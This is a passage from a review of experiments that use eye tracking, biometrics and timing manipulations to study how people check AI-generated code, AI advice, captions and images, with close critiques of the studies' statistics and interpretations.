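Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, interpret short saccades in the opposite way, as a sign of a novice who reads line by line and has trouble identifying the important parts. In their view, an expert makes larger jumps between blocks of code. Their reference saccade length for novices reading well-structured code is about 133 pixels, so the professionals in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, who averaged 85 to 110 pixels, would look like novices. The comparison isn't fair, because a saccade's length in pixels depends on the screen and text size, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on how short saccades are interpreted.

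Both interpretations can be correct, because a beginner may make short saccades when the code is confusing, and a careful expert may make them when a calculation needs close attention. Khojah and colleagues measured only saccades within each segment, so their average leaves out the eye movements people make when they compare separate parts of the code, or the code with the prompt.

Saccade length can also stay the same when people check more. Suppose a reviewer reads six lines with 60 fixations about 100 pixels apart, then rereads them the same way. The number of fixations and total fixation time double, but the average saccade length barely changes. The second reading could reveal a fault that the first one missed. The longer fixation time on labelled code could therefore reflect more thorough checking, which many participants reported, or the same checking at a slower pace. Comparing how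 many planted faults people found in labelled and unlabelled code would have been a much better test.

### Programming with an AI assistant

Unlike reviewers, who see finished code, programmers who use an AI assistant have to judge code while writing a program of their own. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), an early experiment on this situation, compared people programming with Copilot and people programming in pairs. In a pair, the driver types the code while the navigator reads along and comments.

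| Average | With Copilot | As driver | As navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| First fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

People looked at the code for 16% less time with Copilot than as drivers in pair programming, and 12% less than as navigators. The comparison with navigators is more informative because drivers had typed the code themselves. Al Madi concludes that programmers pay less visual attention to code from Copilot. But the code differed between the conditions, so Copilot's code may have been easier to read. The gaze measures also don't show whether people missed more faults when they looked less.

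The different tasks may explain why Al Madi's result seems to conflict with the longer looking in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. Someone who asks Copilot for a function already has an idea of what it should contain and may recognise a suitable suggestion quickly, whereas a reviewer has to work out what another person intended. The reviewers also saw identical code with and without the label, so its readability could not have caused the difference in their looking time.

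Tang and colleagues studied how people find and repair faults in code written by Copilot. Their 28 participants, most of them students, had 20 minutes for each of three Java programs: a pathfinding puzzle, a calculator and a system for managing a zoo. The researchers chose prompts that would lead Copilot to make mistakes, and the programs contained 12 faults in total. One fault was a call to a function that sets the colour of a new lion's feathers. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of the 14 others didn't realise it had.

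| Average | Told about Copilot | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Duration of each fixation | 493 ms | 438 ms | 0.090 |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Participants who knew the code came from Copilot had 23% more fixation time and fixed more of the faults than those who didn't. They did better on eight of the 12 faults, worse on one and equally well on three. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this knowledge probably caused the differences. The evidence is weak by the usual statistical standards, though, because many of the p-values fall between 0.05 and 0.10 and the researchers compared many measures.

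This experiment helps to interpret the finding by Khojah and colleagues that participants looked more at labelled code. Participants in this experiment learned about Copilot before the session began, so the screen had no extra label or highlighting. Their fixation time still increased, which suggests that a belief about who wrote the code can by itself affect how long people look at it.

It's less clear whether the extra looking helped people fix more faults. The informed participants also used Copilot more often for repairs, and reading its new suggestions could have added to their fixation time. They may also have known which kinds of mistakes to expect. In interviews, participants said they checked the logic of AI code more closely because they thought Copilot was better at syntax than at logic.

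Tang and colleagues report only one direct comparison between gaze and success, using the ratio of time on code to time on comments, which in these programs contained the prompts. A higher ratio went with slightly more success, but the correlation was only 0.10, or about 1% of the variation. Its direction is also uncertain, because the researchers interpret the informed group's higher ratio as more attention to the prompts, but by their own definition it would mean more attention to the code.

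Tang and colleagues counted only fixations longer than 200 ms, as did Khojah and colleagues. A minimum this high can exaggerate differences in total time. Suppose someone makes 100 fixations, half lasting 190 ms and half 250 ms. The true total is 22 seconds, but the measured total is only 12.5 seconds because the shorter fixations are excluded. If every fixation becomes 20 ms longer, the true total rises by 9%, to 24 seconds, but the measured total almost doubles because all the fixations now pass the minimum. Real fixation lengths vary more smoothly, so the distortion would usually be smaller. But the informed participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment did have longer fixations on average, so it would be worth repeating the analysis with a lower minimum.

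Elfares and colleagues describe Tang and colleagues' results as an example of automation bias, because people who didn't know about the AI overlooked more logical flaws. This reading is questionable because most of that group didn't realise a machine had written the code, so trust in a machine can't explain why they missed its faults.

### Biometrics and misleading suggestions

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance. They asked 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark to complete two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. They varied the order of the tasks and conditions, and scored each solution against a list of criteria.

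When students used ChatGPT, their ratio of slow theta to faster alpha brain waves was lower during the first task, and they blinked more often during the second. The researchers interpret both results as signs that students were less mentally engaged when ChatGPT did part of the work. People tend to blink less while reading closely, so more blinking could mean that the students read less closely or that they spent part of the task waiting for answers.

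The researchers had predicted shorter fixations with AI, but they do not list fixation duration among the measures that differed between the two conditions. Half of the screen showed a chat in the AI condition and a static web page, such as Google's home page, in the other. Even a clear difference in fixations might therefore have been due to the text available to read.

Skin conductance correlated with students' performance only when they worked without AI. A physical signal that helps predict how well a person programs alone may therefore be much less useful for predicting how well they program with an assistant. The same could be true of gaze, so a measure validated on ordinary programming may not work for checking AI code. However, the scores in this experiment measured the quality of the finished program, not whether students noticed mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

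According to Elfares and colleagues, Prather and colleagues used gaze to study novice programmers, many of whom misunderstood AI code or accepted it without question. Students with less confidence in their abilities were more likely to follow an assistant's misleading suggestions and less able to catch their own mistakes. These students might look at a suggestion for a long time because they don't understand it and still accept it, so a long look would be a poor sign that they had checked it.

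In their own experiment, Elfares and colleagues used gaze to detect this kind of difficulty. They recorded 25 developers reading untidy code and compared measures such as fixation duration and pupil size with reference values from novices. When the measures suggested that someone was struggling, the software added a description of the difficulty to a prompt asking Copilot to improve the code. Developers understood the resulting code more accurately than code improved with their own prompts. The system treats long fixations as a sign that someone needs help, whereas Khojah and colleagues interpret long total fixation times as a sign of extra attention.

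### Which experiments scored missed errors

Few of these experiments can show whether looking longer helps people catch errors in code. Most compared gaze between labels or tools, but not between errors people caught and errors they missed.

| Experiment | Who wrote the code | What the researchers scored | Comparison of gaze on caught and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uwano and colleagues | People | Time to find the fault | No |
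| Smith and colleagues | People | Location and cause of each bug | Yes, over the whole task |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Patches with human author labels | Correct answers and acceptance | No, only between labels |
| Khojah and colleagues | People, with some AI labels | Neither faults found nor faults missed | No |
| Al Madi | Copilot or people | Gaze, with no score for errors | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Copilot | Faults fixed | Only an overall correlation |
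| Burelli and colleagues | Students, with or without ChatGPT | Quality of the finished program | No |
| Elfares and colleagues | Copilot improved existing code | Understanding of the code | No |

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring missed errors in AI code, but participants may have noticed some of the faults they left unfixed. A participant may have seen that the lion had feathers but run out of time, or tried to repair the function and failed. The recordings could help separate missed faults from noticed ones, because the software linked each fixation to a particular word or symbol in the code. Researchers could sort the unfixed faults by gaze, as Kundel and colleagues did with missed nodules, and check the log of edits to see whether the participant had tried to fix them.

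Khojah and colleagues could do something similar with their recordings by comparing the review comments participants wrote on a second screen with the list of planted faults, then counting how many each person reported. This would probably undercount the faults participants noticed, because they knew that nobody was assessing their performance and may not have written everything down. But if they were equally selective in both conditions, researchers could still use the counts to check whether the extra seconds on labelled code were associated with more reported faults.

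## Experiments on people judging AI answers and advice

People usually have only a few sentences to check when an AI system answers a question or recommends a decision. Researchers can make this advice wrong on purpose and score every decision to test whether gaze predicts who will be misled. The evidence so far is weak, partly because some reported prediction scores are no better than always making the same guess.

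### Gaze with correct and incorrect advice

Sun and colleagues asked 54 people to judge 12 factual claims as true or false. The claims came from StrategyQA, a benchmark of questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each claim appeared with supporting evidence. Participants received correct AI advice on four claims, incorrect advice on four and no advice on the other four. The researchers created the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping its length and format about the same.

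| Average | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

Participants made fewer fixations on the claim and evidence when they had correct advice than when they had none. Incorrect advice led to more fixations than correct advice and also delayed participants' first look at the rating questions.

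One plausible explanation is that people stopped reading once the advice agreed with their own view of the evidence, and went back to the evidence when it didn't. The extra fixations would then result from noticing a conflict. The researchers did not compare trials in which people rejected incorrect advice with trials in which they accepted it, so their averages can't show whether people who looked longer were more likely to avoid the error.

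People looked less at the evidence when the advice was correct, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically reliable. Both kinds of advice raised people's confidence without reliably improving their decisions.

Participants also showed no sign of relying on the advice too much. If they had followed it on a fifth of the claims and decided the rest as they would have alone, their accuracy would have been 20 percentage points higher with correct advice than with incorrect advice, because they would have got that fifth all right or all wrong. Their accuracy was actually 5 points lower with correct advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

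The procedure may have made people unusually careful. After every trial with advice, they had to say whether they thought the AI was right, so they soon knew to expect errors. An experiment in which few people are misled provides little evidence about the gaze patterns of misled people.

### Why 79% accuracy can mean nothing

Sun and colleagues also trained computer models to predict from gaze and pupil size whether a participant's decision was correct. Most of the models reached an accuracy of about 0.79 on people whose data they had not been trained on. The researchers conclude that eye tracking carries robust information about whether a decision is correct.

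However, participants made the correct decision about 79% of the time. A rule that ignores the eye data and always predicts "correct" would therefore be right 79% of the time too. For 100 decisions, of which 79 are correct and 21 are wrong, it has these results:

| | Rule predicts "correct" | Rule predicts "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Decision was correct | 79 | 0 |
| Decision was wrong | 21 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, in this case 79 out of 100. The researchers also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "correct" predictions that are right (79 out of 100, or 0.79), and recall is the share of correct decisions that the rule identifies (79 out of 79, or 1). The F1 score is

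F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.79 × 1 / 1.79 = 0.88.

The rule identifies no wrong decisions but still gets a high F1 score, because "correct" is the category being scored here and F1 gives no credit for identifying wrong ones. If "wrong" were that category, the rule's recall would be 0.

A rule that gives every decision the same score has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, because it can't rank correct decisions above wrong ones.

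| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine, eye data | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Random forest, eye data | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression, eye data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Random forest, questionnaire | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Random forest, eye data and questionnaire | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The support vector machine, a standard classification method, scored almost exactly the same as the fixed rule. Logistic regression, a simpler method, was far less accurate but ranked the decisions better. Across all seven models, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The model with the highest AUC would rank a correct decision above a wrong one in 62 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

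Even this modest result may have little to do with how people checked the claims. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their background, their knowledge and experience of AI, and their tendency to trust technology. Models that used only these answers had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64, slightly better than the models that used eye data. Adding the eye data to the answers raised the AUC by at most 0.04, and lowered it for three of the seven models.

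Some models were more accurate when the researchers trained and tested them only on trials with incorrect advice, with accuracy reaching about 0.83. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the link between gaze and accuracy depends on the advice. But participants also made the most correct decisions in that condition, so the fixed rule of always predicting a correct decision does better there too. The support vector machine that scored 0.83 had an AUC of 0.46, slightly below the chance level of 0.5.

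These results don't rule out a useful link between gaze and errors. The researchers totalled gaze over the whole claim and its evidence, so a participant who studied the decisive sentence could have the same totals as someone who reread an irrelevant one. The experiment also produced only about 136 wrong decisions, which is few for training a model.

### Doctors and unsafe recommendations

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave experienced intensive care physicians a more realistic task. In a simulated ward, the physicians examined a mannequin with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and chose doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation on a large screen, and could change their doses. Each physician treated six simulated patients,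 and the AI recommended an unsafe dose for two of them.

The 19 physicians with usable recordings averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The order of the patients is unlikely to explain the difference, because the first recommendation was always safe and people probably look longer at a screen they haven't seen before. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself, not the explanations.

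The researchers measured how far the AI changed each dose with the formula

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

If a physician first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 ml and settled on 200 ml, the influence was 100 / 400, or 0.25. The number of fixations showed no clear correlation with influence, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Physicians looked at unsafe advice more often, but there was no strong evidence that those who looked more were better at resisting it. With 19 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation.

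Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 physicians who took part, including these 19. The physicians said they would stop the AI if it were about to give the dose automatically for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Yet they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues suggest that physicians did not go back to these sources to investigate why the advice might be unsafe.

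The physicians may not have needed to check the advice against the chart, because they had examined the patient and chosen their own doses shortly before they saw it, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme. A physician who has just decided on a small dose can recognise a dangerously large one from memory. A researcher who counted only gaze transitions between the recommendation and the chart would miss this successful check, so the recording has to include what people looked at before the advice appeared.

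*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 56 clinically trained people. Their gaze moved between incorrect advice and the X-ray more often when they could open a card of features to check.

How much people look at AI advice may also depend on how serious a mistake would be. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), a study with 35 participants published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, used eye tracking to investigate how the consequences of errors affect trust in AI. Gaze data alone isn't enough to measure this effect, because how much people look depends on how risky the task seems as well as on their trust. Researchers also need to measure how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

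### Detecting silent disagreement

If gaze showed when someone disagreed with an AI system, the system could offer another answer without asking for feedback. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tested whether gaze reveals disagreement, using 30 people and 154 photographs. Each photograph had a caption of about ten words, which the participants believed a machine had written. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as "keyboard" instead of "phone". For each photograph, one group saw a correct caption and the other saw an incorrect one, so differences between photographs could not explain differences in gaze.

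*Detecting when Users Disagree with Generated Captions*, by Bhatti, Conati and colleagues, is the first analysis of an experiment in which participants spent about five seconds on each caption before agreeing or disagreeing with it. For people whose data the models had not been trained on, the best accuracy in predicting disagreement was 55%. The best F1 score was 0.63, which is lower than the 0.67 that a rule always predicting disagreement would score, given that participants disagreed with 50.5% of the captions.

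Models trained on a single person's data did slightly better, with a best average accuracy of 59%. The results varied widely from person to person, and Bhatti and colleagues take this as a sign that people differ in how they show disagreement. But they tested each personal model on only 20 captions. If every model had a true accuracy of 59%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12, so chance may account for most of the variation.

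Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, reanalysed the same experiment, adding video of the participants' faces. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of disagreements a model identifies and the share of agreements it identifies. A rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however often people disagree.

| Data and model | Balanced accuracy |
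|---|---|
| Face, new people | 50% |
| Gaze and face, new people | 52% |
| Gaze, new people, first attempt | 55% |
| Gaze, new people, after choosing features and time windows | 57% |
| Gaze, personal models with the same settings for everyone | 62% to 63% |
| Gaze, personal models with the best settings for each person | 68% |

The face data didn't help, probably because most participants kept a neutral expression throughout, since one wrong word in a caption is unlikely to make someone frown.

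The 68% in the last row is probably too high. For each person, the researchers tried nine combinations of gaze features and time windows and kept the best score. That score would usually be above average even if all nine combinations were equally good. Each person had about 136 usable trials, so if the true accuracy were 62%, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest of nine independent scores would average about 68%. The nine scores weren't independent, because they came from the same trials, so luck may explain less of the gain than this calculation suggests. A fair estimate would require choosing the settings on some of a person's trials and testing them on others.

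Selim and colleagues support the result with a statistical test that compared each person's best combination with the average of that person's other eight. The best combination scored higher for all 30 people, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen it by its score.

A more basic obstacle to using such a system to catch missed errors is that the models learned to predict whether people disagreed with a caption, and someone who misses an error agrees with it. Participants' answers matched the truth about 89% of the time. Even a perfect disagreement detector would classify them as agreeing with every wrong caption they had accepted as correct.

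Brain recordings have the same limitation. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people viewed AI text that included hallucinations, which are statements the AI has made up. Their brain responses to false and correct words differed only when they recognised the false content, just as people's eyes in the reading experiments slowed only at errors they noticed.

### Looking at the error itself

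Total gaze on an answer includes time spent on many accurate words. A more precise test would measure gaze on the false words and on the passage that contradicts them. Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) collected such data in *Eyes Show the Way* from five people who each compared 500 short claims with source passages averaging 92 words. Some claims contained planted errors, such as a changed name or an added negation.

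The five readers usually began by memorising the claim or its main elements, such as names and numbers. They then scanned the passage for a sentence that resembled the claim and read that sentence closely. In the example the researchers illustrate, nearly all the fixations on the passage fell on the matching sentence, and the words that revealed the error received the most.

This strategy is efficient, but readers chose sentences more by shared wording than by shared meaning. If the source contradicts a claim in different words, a reader may carefully study a similar-looking sentence and never read the one that contradicts the claim. Total dwell time on the source would not reveal this mistake, but measuring dwell time with a separate area of interest for each sentence would.

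Maharaj and colleagues used the gaze recordings to help build a program that finds false claims. Its balanced accuracy was 87.1%, but that figure doesn't measure how well people find them. The study did not test whether looking at the false words predicted that a reader would detect the false claim, though its data would allow such a test. The readers' agreement was 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect, so they sometimes gave different answers to the same claim. At least one reader was wrong in each of those cases, and researchers could check whether that reader had looked at the false words and the matching sentence.

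Longer documents are a harder test because readers can't examine every sentence closely. In *Identifying Trends In How Readers Evaluate Generative AI Writing*, by Storrusten, Modyanova and McCrory, fifteen engineering students looked for errors in four papers, two written by AI and two by a person, while an eye tracker recorded their fixations on the errors. Because the students knew to look for errors, they probably read more critically than someone who just wants information.

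### Looking longer at what people prefer

People may also look at something for longer because they like it. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, showed 30 people a written prompt with two AI images and asked which image they preferred. AI developers collect similar choices to train their models. Each participant made 60 choices, averaging 11 seconds per choice. The researchers planted no errors, and they had removed images with severe flaws from the existing collections they used.

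| Average per choice | Chosen image | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 2.30 s | 2.13 s |
| Fixations | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Revisits | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Participants divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before the decision. They then looked increasingly at the one they were about to choose, reaching about 80% of the time when they pressed the key. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy.

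Gaze measures other than the location of the last fixation still predicted 68% of the choices. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the decision. But the dwell times covered the whole trial, including its final second. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second, and the person looks only at the two images, the chosen image gets 0.65 seconds and the other gets 0.35. This 0.30-second difference is larger than the total difference of 0.17 seconds in the table, so the cascade could account for all of the extra dwell time. The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis without the last second.

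The cascade is a problem for studies that ask people to choose between two AI answers, one of them wrong. Participants who choose the correct answer will tend to look at it longer just before they respond, even if they never checked either answer. A researcher might then mistake this longer look, which is an effect of choosing, for close inspection that led to the choice. In a related finding, *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, by He, Liu and colleagues, reports that eye movements recorded while people read pairs of AI passages help predict which passage they will prefer.

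Frequent gaze transitions may also be a sign of indecision rather than thorough checking. Participants with low confidence in their choice shifted their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those with high confidence. The number of transitions distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always predicting "uncertain".

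### Looking longer at difficult text

Text difficulty affects gaze even when there is nothing to check. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a set of eye-movement recordings of people evaluating chatbot responses, reading measures correlated strongly with word length. People will therefore tend to look longer at a response full of long technical terms than at a plainly written one, regardless of which contains an error.

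Differences in text difficulty complicate comparisons between AI and human writing. In *RtR-AI* (2025), 13 people read passages by human authors and passages generated by AI. According to ScienceNews' *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, the researchers had asked Microsoft Copilot to imitate various writers. Participants made shorter fixations on the AI passages, and more of them per second, a pattern closer to skimming. But the AI passages also had shorter sentences and fewer long words, so participants may simply have found them easier to read.

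The result also shows why researchers need to consider fixation counts and durations together. Suppose someone makes 4 fixations a second averaging 220 ms on an AI passage, and 3.5 a second averaging 250 ms on a human one. The count suggests more attention to the AI passage and the average duration suggests less, but total fixation time is almost the same, at 880 and 875 ms per second.

The AI passages were worded more simply, so if they had contained errors and readers had missed more of them, the simpler wording would have been as plausible a cause as misplaced trust in AI. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author, as the experiments with labelled code did.

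## Experiments that change how people look

In most of the experiments so far, people chose how long to look. Those who looked longer may already have noticed the error, had a harder item, or been less skilled. Researchers can rule out these explanations by assigning viewing time at random. This balances item difficulty and skill across the groups, and noticing an error no longer affects how much time a person gets.

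Random assignment shows that a change to the task had an effect, but not that looking produced it. Suppose a researcher leaves a source passage on the screen for longer for half the participants. Average looking time on the passage rises from 4 to 6 seconds, and detection rises from 60% to 68%. Then

effect of one second of looking = change in detection / change in looking time = 8 / 2 = 4 percentage points.

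This calculation, called an instrumental-variable estimate, is valid only if the change affects detection solely by changing how people look. A longer display may come close to meeting this condition, but a red warning beside the answer would not, because it would also give people a reason to distrust the answer.

### Waiting for the advice

The early experiments mostly changed when people saw the AI's advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) slowed down algorithms that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Participants could not inspect the advice during the wait because it had not appeared yet, but in interviews they said they used the time to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating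 with the algorithm's.

Slow responses can also reduce trust in algorithms' predictions but not in people's, as Efendić and colleagues found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020). Lower trust can't fully explain the results of Park and colleagues, though, because it would also have made people follow the good algorithms less.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared making people wait with other cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt quick, habitual judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that medicine and aviation first used such methods, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Participants in the 2021 study looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated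 AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

In one forcing design, participants waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the second, they made their own choice before seeing it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table uses data from 199 people to compare these designs with ones that showed the advice immediately.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
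|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice but hardly changed their accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Each average has a margin of error of several points, so this drop is uncertain, but it suggests that people also became more reluctant to follow good advice.

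The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, although only one imposed a wait. People who never clicked the button had no advice to follow, so some of the improvement may have come from people who didn't look at the advice. The researchers did not track eye movements.

### More time with the advice on the screen

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied how long people had to consider an AI system's advice. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. Each person worked with all four durations, in random order. The researchers reversed a correct AI prediction for eight of the 36 students.

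Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In a linear fit, disagreement rose by about 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the time available, so the result may show that 10 seconds was too short for some people rather than that people benefit from long inspection.

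Extra time did not seem to help participants catch the AI's own mistakes. The researchers' figures imply that the AI was also wrong about seven of the 28 students whose predictions they had not altered. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28 predictions at every time setting, so they could have caught at most about 40% of the seven mistakes. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) suggests that the chart may contain an error because the 10% figure is so low.

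The second experiment, with 479 people, used only the AI's own mistakes. The researchers had trained the AI without three of the facts that participants could see, so people had a chance to correct it. Some groups got more time when the AI had low confidence. The results below are for students about whom the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Time per student | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
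| AI advice, same time for every student | 18 s | 36.4% |
| AI advice, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| AI advice, more time and a label giving the AI's confidence | 25 s | 43.8% |
| No AI advice | 25 s | 61.8% |

Seven extra seconds raised accuracy by only 1 point, though the first experiment suggested a gain of about 7. Accuracy rose by another 6 points when people also saw a label saying the AI was unsure. Rastogi and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the time, since no group had the label without the extra time. Removing the AI's advice made a much larger difference than either the label or the extra time.

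Collins also points out that the groups that followed wrong advice less often followed correct advice less often too. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group. Participants had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate. Its real accuracy in the test was about 60%.

### Limiting how long an image is visible

A much larger experiment comes closer to isolating looking time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali and colleagues asked visitors to a public website whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The main phase collected about 540,000 answers from more than 37,000 people. After a visitor's first five images, the website randomly assigned each later image a viewing time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or no time limit.

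| Display time | AI images identified correctly | Gain per extra second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 72% | – |
| 5 s | 77% | 1.25 points |
| 10 s | 80% | 0.6 points |
| 20 s | 82% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 72% to 77% between 1 and 5 seconds of viewing, and then levelled off. People therefore did not simply become more suspicious as they looked longer, because calling more images fake would have lowered their accuracy on the real ones.

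Longer viewing helped more with some kinds of flaw than others. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images containing objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings. It improved by 11% on images with flaws in anatomy or style, which people can often notice at a glance. For one image, 27% of people identified it as AI-generated after one second, compared with 70% after 20 seconds.

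*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 165 people who chose their own viewing times. Their slower answers were more accurate than their fast ones, which were close to guesses. Motivation could explain that correlation if motivated people both looked longer and tried harder. It can't explain the results of Kamali and colleagues, because the website set the viewing time separately for each image.

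Display time is still only an upper limit on how long people looked, and the researchers had no eye tracker to measure the actual time. Visitors also knew the time limit before the image appeared, so they may have looked at the image differently when they expected only a second. They received no advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether more time helps people resist an AI recommendation.

### A card that directs people to the evidence

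In their chest X-ray experiment, Han and colleagues changed the interface instead of the time and measured gaze. The participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether 24 X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's recommendation was wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for, such as a blunted corner at the bottom of the lung, but gave no diagnosis.

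| When the AI was wrong | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze transitions between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Gaze transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the X-ray (fixations only) | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card increased gaze transitions by 41% and dwell time on the X-ray by 20%. The share of time people spent on the X-ray did not change reliably, so they took longer overall rather than shifting their gaze from the advice to the image.

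It's unclear whether the card helped people reject wrong advice. They rejected it in 86 of 168 decisions without the card and 95 of 168 with it. There were only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would have rejected about half. Even if every decision had been independent, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Han and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

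The extra 0.86 seconds of looking may not fully explain the 5.3-point difference, so dividing one by the other (about 6 points per second) isn't a valid estimate of the effect of looking longer. Someone who learns from the card that fluid blunts the corner of the lung could recognise the sign without looking any longer. The group with the card also included more medical students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and less experienced readers may look longer anyway.

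The software also recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how often people rejected wrong advice when they did and didn't make one of these checks.

| Wrong advice rejected | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| After a recorded check | 29 of 48 (60%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| With no recorded check | 57 of 120 (48%) | 53 of 105 (50%) |

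In both groups, checking was associated with more rejection of the advice. But people chose whether to check, and those who already doubted the advice had more reason to.

### Looking sooner without correcting more

Balaskas and colleagues used a shopping assistant to test whether explanations help people supervise software that acts for them. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports eye-tracking data from 72 people who each completed three shopping tasks. The assistant sometimes only recommended products and sometimes filled the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, all of which the shopper could undo. One group read brief statements of what the assistant was doing. The other also saw a preview of each action and the reason for it.

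When the assistant acted, people with the preview looked at the changed cart or controls 331 ms sooner. The researchers call this a shorter verification latency, but it measures how soon people first looked, not how long they spent checking. The preview also added at least 4.7 seconds of dwell time on the chat, where there was more to read. It did not increase gaze transitions between the chat and the controls, and the statistical model implies about 30% fewer when the assistant acted.

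People with the preview were about as likely as the others to override the assistant by reversing at least one of its choices. The odds ratio was 0.92, where 1 would mean no difference. With a p-value of 0.84, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1, so the preview could have halved or doubled the odds of an override.

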